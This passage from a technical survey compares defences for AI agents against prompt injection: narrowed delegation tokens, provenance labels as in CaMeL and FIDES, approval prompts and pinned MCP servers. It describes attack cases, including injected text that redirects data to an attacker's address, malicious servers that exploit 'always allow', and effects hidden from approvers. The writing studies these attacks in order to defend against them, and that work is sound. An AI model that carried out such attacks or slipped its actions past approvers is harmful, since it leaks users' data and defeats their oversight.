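that the child doesn't outlive the parent, and that the chain hasn't exceeded its maximum length. The gateway needs only the original issuer's public key, which can verify tokens but can't create them. This removes the problem of sharing *K*. Each child also contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can pass off a token made for one task as part of another task's chain.

In an example from the first version of the draft, Niyikiza starts with a token that lasts an hour and covers searching an index and reading the files in a data folder. Its holder can pass these rights on but can't use them. The holder issues a child token that lets a second agent read one quarterly report for half an hour.

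To use one of these tokens, an agent must sign each call's tool name and exact arguments with its private key, so copying the token isn't enough. A gateway accepts each signature for about a minute. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, it must also remember which signatures it has seen and refuse repeats. The extra protection suits agents because their tokens can end up in a model's context or in messages to other agents.

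It can be hard to tell whether one restriction is narrower than another. Suppose a parent token forbids the values "a" and "b", and a child forbids only "a". The child's list is shorter, but the child has more authority because it permits "b". The draft uses simple comparison rules that reject any case they can't decide, including some tokens that are in fact narrower. Niyikiza describes this comparison as the novel part of the design, and its formal verification is still in progress.

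The claims about confused deputies became more careful between the March and June versions. In March, the claim was that when an agent has a narrowed token, "there is no ambient authority to confuse". In June, it was that a token covering more than one resource "can still be steered within its scope". The June wording is right, since injected text could still lead an agent to pick the wrong one of two permitted files.

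| | Macaroon | OAuth token exchange | Niyikiza's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the new token? | The holder | The authorization server | The holder |
| Can the new token be broader? | No | The standard doesn't forbid it | No |
| What does a checker need? | The secret root key | Depends on the token | The issuer's public key |
| Can a thief use a copy? | Yes, within its restrictions | Depends on the token | Only with the holder's private key |

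Since January 2020, token exchange has been on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Niyikiza's proposal is an individual draft that no IETF working group has backed. The current version, dated 15 June 2026, expires on 17 December unless a new one replaces it. Niyikiza, whose company Tenuo has a reference implementation, has asked the OAuth working group whether the problem is within its scope. *Agent Delegation Chain* takes a similar approach, and the plan is for the two drafts to converge. For now, a developer can't expect an outside service to accept tokens based on either draft.

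### Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent can also delegate without handing over a token at all. In DelegateGuard, the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built, every grant is an entry in a table outside the model. It records who holds the grant, its purpose, the permitted kinds of data *L*, operations *O* and destinations *S*, and how many more times the holder's authority may pass to another agent, *d*. An agent can create a child grant only if the child's purpose falls within the parent's and

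*L*(child) ⊆ *L*(parent), *O*(child) ⊆ *O*(parent), *S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent), *d*(child) < *d*(parent).

In one test task, a coordinating agent is allowed to read and rework confidential contract clauses and send them to the user or to internal destinations. It gives a formatting agent a grant to rework the clauses and send them only to the user. If text in the contract leads the coordinator to add an outside web address to that grant, the monitor does not create the grant. The formatter therefore never gets permission to send anything to that address, whatever it reads later.

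Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant made from it. Before each action, the monitor checks that every grant in the chain back to the user is still active. This is useful when agents take work from a queue, because an agent may start its part after the user has cancelled the task.

Designers have to trade offline checks against immediate cancellation. DelegateGuard can cancel grants immediately because every action goes through a monitor with an up-to-date table. A gateway can check Niyikiza's tokens without contacting anyone, but it then cannot detect that a token has been cancelled. Niyikiza's draft leaves cancellation to other documents and relies on short token lifetimes. A macaroon can require a fresh statement that the access is still valid, but fetching that statement means contacting a server.

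In scripted tests, a fixed list of permitted destinations leaked no more often than DelegateGuard, so keeping data away from unapproved addresses didn't require anything so elaborate. DelegateGuard's advantage was in two other kinds of attack, with five cases of each:

| Attack | Fixed list of destinations | DelegateGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send data to a destination outside the grant | Stopped | Stopped |
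| Act after the user has cancelled the task | Stopped 0 of 5 | Stopped 5 of 5 |
| Send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination | Stopped 0 of 5 | Stopped 5 of 5 |
| Put a secret in a permitted public comment | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The ten cases confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often agents continue cancelled tasks in practice. The wrong-data result also depends on accurate labels. Tran-Truong and colleagues want the software that connects an agent to each data source to attach the labels. But in their tests against an attacker who exploited the rules, the monitor relied on labels the agent declared itself. An agent that declares no labels will pass this check, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

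Muruaga's design, called the Agentic Principal Chain, adds a budget for possible damage. The operator gives each resource *r* a damage rating *h*(*r*). Let *R*ᵢ be the resources that the *i*-th agent in a chain may use and *B*ᵢ its remaining budget. The agent can then affect only

Reachᵢ = {*r* in *R*ᵢ : *h*(*r*) ≤ *B*ᵢ}.

Each agent's permitted resources are a subset of the previous agent's. Its budget ceiling is no higher, and everything the previous agent has already spent counts against it, so its remaining budget is no larger either. Therefore Reachᵢ ⊆ Reachᵢ₋₁, and an attacker who takes over the fourth agent in a chain can affect only what the third could already affect.

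The theorem still holds if every agent passes on everything it has. The other rules don't force much narrowing either. DelegateGuard requires only the number of further delegations to shrink, and Niyikiza's draft permits a child token with the same tools and arguments as its parent. All of these rules prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it holds, but somebody still has to decide how much the next agent needs. If an agent makes that decision, injected text can influence it. Niyikiza warns that a misled agent in the middle of a chain can narrow a token to suit the attacker, for example to exactly the file the attacker wants.

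### AGENTCAP's results on two benchmarks

*AGENTCAP* describes a system that issues a separate token for each kind of action just before the agent needs it. When the model proposes a call, it also picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal and, if it passes, signs a token. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server.

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. It also sets an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls, and lists other tokens that the agent must already hold or may not hold at the same time. For example, in the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent must first obtain a token for looking up the balance, and the recipient must come from a source trusted under the policy.

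An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Let *b* be the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations. The child's action and resource must be the same as the parent's, with

*b*(child) ≤ *b*(parent), *e*(child) ≤ *e*(parent), *d*(child) < *d*(parent).

An agent can therefore pass on fewer calls or less time, but it can't narrow a token for a folder to one file inside it. As written, the rule also compares each child only with its parent, so an agent with a budget of five calls could give five to each of three helpers. Limiting the total would require something like Wei and Xiong's shared ledger.

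The researchers tested the system on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
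| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, agents completed between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AGENTCAP than without it.

The drops in successful attacks are too large to be chance results of a single run. The small changes in completed tasks are less certain, because the researchers ran each condition only once and can't report how much the results vary. The two zero success rates don't prove that attacks never work. Even if the 949 AgentDojo attacks were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could have produced no successes, and they aren't independent because many share a task or an injected instruction. Nobody has yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

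The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmarks' user tasks, then froze them before the tests, which prevented them from adjusting the rules to the results. But they knew every task in advance, unlike the operator of a general-purpose assistant. In Progent, an earlier system, a model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks as AGENTCAP, but the agent completed only 59.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% with AGENTCAP. Some of that difference may come from the hand-written policies rather than from how AGENTCAP enforces them.

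It is also unclear how much the tokens contributed. AGENTCAP checks where important arguments came from, and the benchmark results don't separate the effect of that check from the effects of the others. In a small scenario with three malicious calls, a version with only expiry times and call limits let eight calls through before the budget ran out, which suggests those two limits do little by themselves. The benchmarks don't test delegation between agents either. The evidence for that part is that AGENTCAP rejected all nine scripted attempts to widen or reuse delegated authority.

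### The first grant and the missing checks

Every narrowed credential starts from a first grant, and later checks treat that grant as correct. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't by keeping DelegateGuard's monitor the same and trying eleven versions of the grants and data labels it relied on.

Attacks succeeded only when the grant included an extra outside destination, in which case 30 of 45 attacks got through. The other 15 failed only because they came after the user had cancelled the task. Granting extra kinds of data or an unneeded operation did no harm without a new destination. Leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 harmless runs.

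An operator would notice a missing permission on the first day because nothing would work. An extra destination is more dangerous because every ordinary task still works and nobody has a reason to check the grant until an attack succeeds.

Software can find some of these mistakes. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks a policy before use by listing the combinations of access it allows. The program found that two contradictory rules in a customer service policy prevented the agent from ever getting permission to delete a customer. The banking policy had a similar fault. If people who design such a system contradict themselves with eleven or fewer permissions, ordinary developers probably will too. But the program can't detect that a policy trusts the wrong source, because that depends on facts outside the policy.

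The checks also have to cover every way the agent can act. A coding agent that can run shell commands or open its own network connections can send data without going through the monitor. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore want network rules that prevent agents from contacting arbitrary addresses.

It also matters where tokens are checked. Suppose a gateway in front of the developer's repository server accepts only narrow tokens, but the server still uses its own broad token at the code host. The gateway then limits what the assistant can ask for without reducing the server operator's access. If the code host accepted narrow tokens, the developer could give the operator one of those instead. Such tokens would have reduced what the thieves in the Drift and Vercel cases could do, but only if the services that issued the stolen tokens had supported them.

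### Harm within the permitted scope

Even with a correct grant and a check on every action, DelegateGuard let secrets leak through public code-review comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues trace this to a general limit, their Proposition 1: a monitor that ignores message contents can't keep secrets out of a permitted destination that outsiders can read.

The proof compares two messages. Suppose the developer's assistant may use private code to write a public reply, and it proposes the harmless comment "this bug affects us too". The monitor checks only six facts: who is acting, for what purpose, with which kind of data, by which operation, where the data will go and whether the grant is still active. It allows the comment. The assistant then proposes a second comment that contains a password from the same code. All six facts are the same, so the monitor must allow this comment too, and the stranger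 reads the password. Zhu and Wang's argument about identical transaction records has the same form.

The proof suggests two ways to prevent leaks. The first is to allow no destination that outsiders can read. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every permitted destination as internal, all of DelegateGuard's leaks disappeared. When they added three more tasks with public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked, so the problem wasn't limited to code review.

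The second is to check the content, which works best when someone can list the acceptable messages in advance. Niyikiza's March draft includes a restriction that limits an argument to a set of values. A token could use this restriction to permit only the developer's three prewritten replies, and Proposition 1 would no longer apply because the gateway would be checking the text. For free text, Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend adding a monitor that examines content. The simple monitor they tested blocked the secrets but also blocked most legitimate messages.

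Muruaga instead forbids certain combinations of actions. The monitor tracks what the agents do during a session, and once one of them has read confidential data, the monitor blocks any later attempt to send anything outside. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of actions that the policy bans, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome, because the monitor blocks whichever action would complete the pair.

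Muruaga tested this by supplying the attacker's calls directly, so that the results didn't depend on a model's behaviour. In InjecAgent, the rules stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair from the policy, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. An attacker can also read the data in one session and send it in the next, because the record of past actions covers only one session.

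The combination rules were part of a larger set of checks that made agents less useful. On AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate under attack was 13.9 percentage points lower with the full set, or 8.6 points lower when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval. The loss would be greater for the developer's assistant, because the developer asked it to read private code and then post in public. Muruaga allows a policy to exempt a pair that the declared task needs, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that pair.

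Some attacks need only one action. InjecAgent also contains 510 attacks that do direct harm, and 60.4% of these got past Muruaga's rules because the action was within the agent's scope and did not complete a forbidden pair. An agent that may create calendar events can create one for an attacker, and that request has the same type as one made for the user. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to check the arguments or where they came from.

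## Does tracking where data came from help?

*Information-flow control* can catch permitted actions that carry the wrong data or take their target from an attacker's text. It records the origin, or *provenance*, of all the data an agent handles and checks that record before each action. AGENTCAP's rule that a payment's recipient must come from a trusted source is a small example.

### Two labels and how they combine

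Each piece of data has two labels. The first is *untrusted* if an outsider could have written the data and *trusted* otherwise. The second is either *public* or *private*. An issue on the developer's public tracker is untrusted and public, while her company's code is trusted and private.

Data derived from several sources gets the strictest label of each kind, so anything based on both the issue and the code is untrusted and private. A language model may use any part of its input, so its output normally gets the combined labels of everything in its context.

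A label can list who may read the data instead of just marking it "private". When data is combined, only people allowed to read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them, has also sent him a message. A reply based on both messages has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

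Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic rules:

- *Integrity.* An action with consequences may go ahead only if it depends on trusted data alone.
- *Confidentiality.* Data with permitted readers *S* may go to a destination with readers *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

The second rule limits what injected text can leak but doesn't stop it from causing other harm, such as deleting a file. Some policies allow a call that meets either rule, so a user can deliberately release private data if no untrusted text is involved. For example, *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents with a setting that allows network requests if all the data the shell has read is public or all of it is trusted.

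### CaMeL plans before it reads

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A *privileged* model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead, so the agent sends the document there even though its plan hasn't changed.

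Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL (2025), adds provenance to the two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which work together as follows:

1. *Plan.* The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before it could have seen any outside text.
2. *Run.* An interpreter, which contains no language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Here it fetches the notes.
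3. *Extract.* The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. *Tag.* The interpreter attaches each value's sources and permitted readers to it. Bob's address came from the notes, so it inherits their tags.
5. *Check.* Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. For an unknown address, the system can ask the user.

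Injected text can change the address but can't add a step to the program.

The capabilities in CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") are the tags in step 4. Unlike an object capability, which lets its holder act on something, a CaMeL tag only describes a value. A tag that lists Bob as a reader doesn't give anyone a way to send him the value. The program calls tools by name, and the interpreter checks separately whether each call may go ahead.

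Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo with two newer models:

| Model | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

The attack counts cover only runs that finished. The task percentages come from 16 tasks, each run three times, and the 37.5% figures have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

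Planning first stopped most attacks even without the checks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. But the plan gives little protection if the user asks the agent to do whatever a file says. In two of the five successful attacks, the model had responded to such a request by writing a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose which tool to call.

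The checks stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL on all four parts of AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Many of these tasks require a data flow that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details come from an untrusted file. TypeGuard, another system with such policies, completed 15 of 21 tasks on AgentDojo's Slack tests with its checks off and 8 with them on. Its developers suggest asking the user when a task needs a forbidden flow.

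### FIDES decides one step at a time

CaMeL's program has to account for every step in advance. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, as most agents do. FIDES keeps a combined label for the whole conversation, so if an untrusted email entered it, everything the model proposed afterwards would also be untrusted, and the integrity rule would block many useful tools.

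FIDES avoids this by using a variable to store any result that would make the conversation's label stricter. The model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents.

Some tasks depend on the contents of untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any of three emails requests one. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and show the main model the answer. A policy may accept this because the answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The quarantined model then puts the meeting's details into a second variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false calendar entry, but could not get the main model to send an email instead.

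With GPT-4o and the checks on, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. By the same standard, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its checks. The checks again reduced the number of completed tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-4o, ordinary agent | GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | o1, ordinary agent | o1, FIDES with checks |
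| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

With the checks on, the average loss with o1 was about 23 points. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which better fits the 6.3 points they measured with o1 and no checks. FIDES's completion rate was still about 16 points higher than an ordinary agent's under similar checks, so hiding untrusted results in variables does help an agent complete more tasks within the rules.

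The security result depends on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so every attack came through a field already labelled untrusted. Their payment policy also checked only whether the call came from a trusted context and ignored the labels on its arguments, so an account number from an untrusted file could pass. FIDES can require a trusted recipient, but these tests didn't use that option for payments.

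### Attempts to reduce the cost

Planning in advance reduces task completion less with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of CaMeL agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests had no policy checks. A better model may find more plans that such checks allow, but it can't complete a task that requires a data flow they forbid.

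*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that takes security policies into account. It completed more tasks and relied less on human approval than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without showing them to their planners. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it runs. If a policy requires approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, CaMeL might detect that the approval is missing only at the last step. CaMeLoT detects this at the start and prompts the model to repair the plan.

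Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose model can mark certain untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the plan. The agent tests and repairs its plan in a simulated environment first, so outside text can't influence that decision. With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate. Two of 432 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file that the attacker had replaced, so provenance couldn't settle whether to allow the payment.

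*TACIT*, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), keeps a single agent and checks the code it writes. Garby and colleagues cite one successful attack in 1,926 trials across AgentDojo. It resulted from a quirk in the benchmark's scoring, which counts an attack as successful if the agent quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's words. The same quirk accounts for one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original tests.

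These defenses also differ in token use. In tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use for a variant of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a variant of FIDES. The FIDES variant sent the planner the full history at every step, while the CaMeL variant planned once.

### Where labels get lost

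Labels work only if every part of the system passes them on. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step that the program doesn't take. If a program changes a public value only when a private condition is true, an unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so repeated attempts can reveal private data bit by bit. FIDES isn't designed to stop such indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that stopping them would rule out almost every public action after the agent had read something private.

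Agents can also lose the labels that record where data came from when they hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2 and asked them to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data elsewhere. The first two agents handled the instruction only as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the email that the injection requested.

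Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately and keeps the tags on the data. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks per model, the attacks' average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model could still succeed.

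A system that labels only some transfers has a larger gap. In the MCP-style software that Liu tested, the default check applied only to data in a special channel. Once a program had permission to read the data in full, it could pass the same text to another tool as an ordinary argument, without the label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructs such flows from an agent's records afterwards, which can help an investigator but can't block the action. On its developers' own benchmark, it scored 0.928 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

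### The coding assistant with labels

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's MCP server. These mark material from public repositories as untrusted and public, and material from private ones as trusted and private. The "trusted" label may be too broad, since a private repository can contain documentation from outside packages.

Suppose the developer's servers supplied similar labels and her assistant used CaMeL. From her request, the privileged model might write this program:

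```
for issue in read_issues("this week"):
    name = ask_quarantined("Which function fails?", issue)
    code = search_private_code(name)
    reply = ask_quarantined("Does our code have this bug?", issue, code)
    post_comment(issue, reply)
```

The interpreter would track these labels:

| Value | Trusted? | Who may read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `issue` | No | Anyone |
| `name` | No | Anyone |
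| `code` | No, because an untrusted name selected it | The company |
| `reply` | No | The company |

If the stranger uses the issue to ask for an edit to the private code, nothing happens, because the program contains no edit. If the stranger asks for a password from the code, the quarantined model may put the password in `reply`. The interpreter then blocks the comment, because it would be public and only the company may read `reply`.

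An honest reply such as "our code has the same bug" has the same labels as the password, so the interpreter can't distinguish the two, just as DelegateGuard's monitor couldn't. The developer would have to read the reply to every issue and decide whether to publish it, unless her policy allowed a fixed set of answers. If she asked the assistant only to sort public issues, it could work without interrupting her.

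An agent that keeps one label for the whole conversation would ask even more often. After reading one issue and some private code, it would need her approval even for an unrelated public comment. Microsoft announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers in May, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), and acknowledged there that combining labels this way can be too cautious.

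### When the server can't be trusted

These checks assume that an attacker can't choose the labels. In Microsoft's design for MCP, a server can send labels with its results, so a hostile server could mark an attacker's text as trusted, or private data as public. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that MCP has no field for the kinds of data a server may handle. Microsoft suggests inferring missing labels from a tool's annotations, such as whether it deals with the outside world, but the server writes those too.

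The host should therefore label an unfamiliar server's results as untrusted, whatever the server claims, and treat anything it sends to that server as disclosed to the operator. Microsoft has published a gateway that can add labels for servers that don't supply them, though someone has to write the rules for each tool. In Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's results as trusted and public by default, so neither rule restricts what the agent does with them. Microsoft has asked users whether it should make the default stricter.

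Tool poisoning is another problem, because Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The planning model reads these descriptions, so a poisoned one could influence the plan before any labels apply.

Correct labels can't control what a server's code does after it receives a call, so they wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp` from copying emails. A server could also keep private data from one call and return it in a later one. If the host labelled each result based only on the current call, that data could come back labelled public.

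*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a *broker* that controls what a tool's code can store and which outside addresses it can contact. The broker keeps labels on stored data between calls and lets data go only to addresses cleared to receive it. Using a broker requires control over the computer where the code runs. The developer doesn't control the computer that runs her remote repository server, so labels can help her only before she sends private data to the server's operator.

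## Do approval prompts, pinned versions and server vetting help?

Data labels and narrow tokens require changes to hosts, servers or outside services. The developer already has simpler controls. She can refuse a server launch or a tool call, pin a server's version, choose vetted servers, and run local servers in a sandbox.

### What an approval covers

When a host shows the launch command before a one-click installation, Model Context Protocol's security guidance also requires it to say that the command is potentially dangerous and runs code on the user's computer. The host should highlight risky parts of the command and warn that the server will have the same privileges as the client. These measures can expose a malicious command, but many servers start with an ordinary command that downloads and runs a package without showing what the package will do. The fake cryptocurrency servers did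 their damage at launch, before any later prompt could appear.

Approvals during a task have a similar gap. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the records that coding agents make when they ask for permission. They use the term *approval laundering* for cases where a record includes the exact command but omits something the command sets off.

In one example, Claude Code asked to install the packages needed by Vite, an open-source tool for building websites. The prompt showed the exact command, which the researchers recorded as permission to run a process. The installation then started another script and wrote files to the project's folder. None of this was malicious, and anyone who knows package installers would have expected the files.

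A call to a documentation tool was harder to anticipate. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and Qwen Code each made the call through MCP, and the records included the tool's name. The call also used the network because the server was remote. A 123-byte settings file in the project showed that the server was remote, which knowing how MCP works wouldn't reveal because tool servers can be local or remote.

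Zhang and colleagues prove that some gaps of this kind defeat any approver. For example, two copies of a project can have the same build command and settings file, but the command starts a different script in each. One script writes a file, and the other also makes a network request. A policy that permits file changes and forbids network use should allow the first build and deny the second.

An approver can't distinguish two builds if everything it can see is the same for both, as in Zhu and Wang's proof about identical transaction records. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the approver would allow both builds with the same probability *p*. It would need *p* = 1 to always allow the first and *p* = 0 to always deny the second. The proof no longer applies once the approver sees the script, so the remedy is to give the approver more information before it decides.

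The team compared 111 approval records with what happened afterwards to find out which information was missing. They counted a record as incomplete if it omitted any of six broad kinds of effect that they observed: running a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container, or calling an MCP tool.

| Information available | Incomplete records, of 111 | In 60 purpose-built tests | In 11 runs on real projects |
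| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The record alone | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Also what such commands normally do | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Also the project's settings and scripts | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The other 40 runs, which compared different agents on shared tests, had no incomplete records. Most of the gaps come from tests that the researchers built to contain such workflows, so the 40 in 111 is not an estimate of how often users approve something incomplete. The team had evidence that someone or something permitted the command in only 8 of the 40 incomplete cases. They could not fully establish in any of them that what ran was exactly what was approved.

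They also built software that reads a project's settings and scripts before the decision and adds the predicted effects to the record. On 17 workflows from previously unseen projects, this reduced missing effects from 10 to 3. But the policy that used these predictions triggered another approval request in 17 of 18 cases, including one that failed during set-up. In 9 of the 17 cases that ran, the extra request was for a workflow with no kind of effect beyond those the command already implied. The team later tried a stricter rule on the same data. It triggered requests in only 7 cases but missed 2 of the 7 workflows whose effects were not fully clear from the command alone.

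An attacker who controls a script can also try to disguise its effects. When the researchers rewrote the network script in five ways, their check blocked three versions and let two through. The categories are also coarse. "Network" doesn't name a destination, so a complete record of an email sent through `postmark-mcp` would look the same with or without the hidden copy.

### How people answer the prompts

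More information helps only if people use it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can recognize the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying step.

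Each volunteer saw one type of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
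| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding information to the approval prompt cut the share of unsafe requests that people approved from 55.0% to 32.5%. The benefit of rearranging that information is less certain, with an adjusted 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where most requests are harmless and nobody has just asked them to look for unsafe ones.

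Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that traces where a file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked actions itself instead of asking a person, one agent carried out 5.0% of unsafe effects, down from 43.3%. If software can establish that an action breaks the user's stated rule, there is little reason to ask the user to approve it.

Too many prompts can make approval less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard that asks a reviewer five times with one that asks about everything. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so a harmful action is more likely to get through. This is a serious objection to the policy that asked in 17 of 18 cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some evidence from practice. User approval contributed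 to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap.

Many hosts let users choose "always allow", which stops the prompts and so gives up per-call authorization for whatever it applies to. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code by the security company OX Security. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of the kind that often contains passwords and got it without another prompt. According to OX Security's summary, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour and that the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary. The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5, but a newer one wouldn't change what the permission covers.

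### Pinning a server and everything under it

An approval also provides little assurance about code that changes later. To prevent such changes, a user can *pin* a server by telling the launcher to run one exact version. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that the security company Corelight pinned a server to one release, yet it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks without anyone changing its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

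The pin had fixed only the server's own package. One community server's project supplied a *lock file*, which lists an exact version and a cryptographic fingerprint for every dependency, but the launcher skipped it. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions from PyPI again based on the package's general requirements. Another server, which the assistant started 162 times in a week, had 19 separate builds of the same release in storage.

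The servers on that administrator's computer connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. A malicious version of any of their dependencies would have run with the same access. Zorz reports no such compromise at Corelight, but a worm reached MCP-themed packages on PyPI in June 2026.

James Lagermann, the Corelight director who found the problem, reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build. Fetching only at installation or build is safer, because a user who installs once keeps the dependencies she got. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

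Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each to a specific version of the source code, installing it once from a lock file with fingerprints, launching the installed copy directly and switching off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their package lists always matched those from the day of installation. The trial was short, but there is no obvious reason why a longer one would end differently, because the launcher no longer selected package versions.

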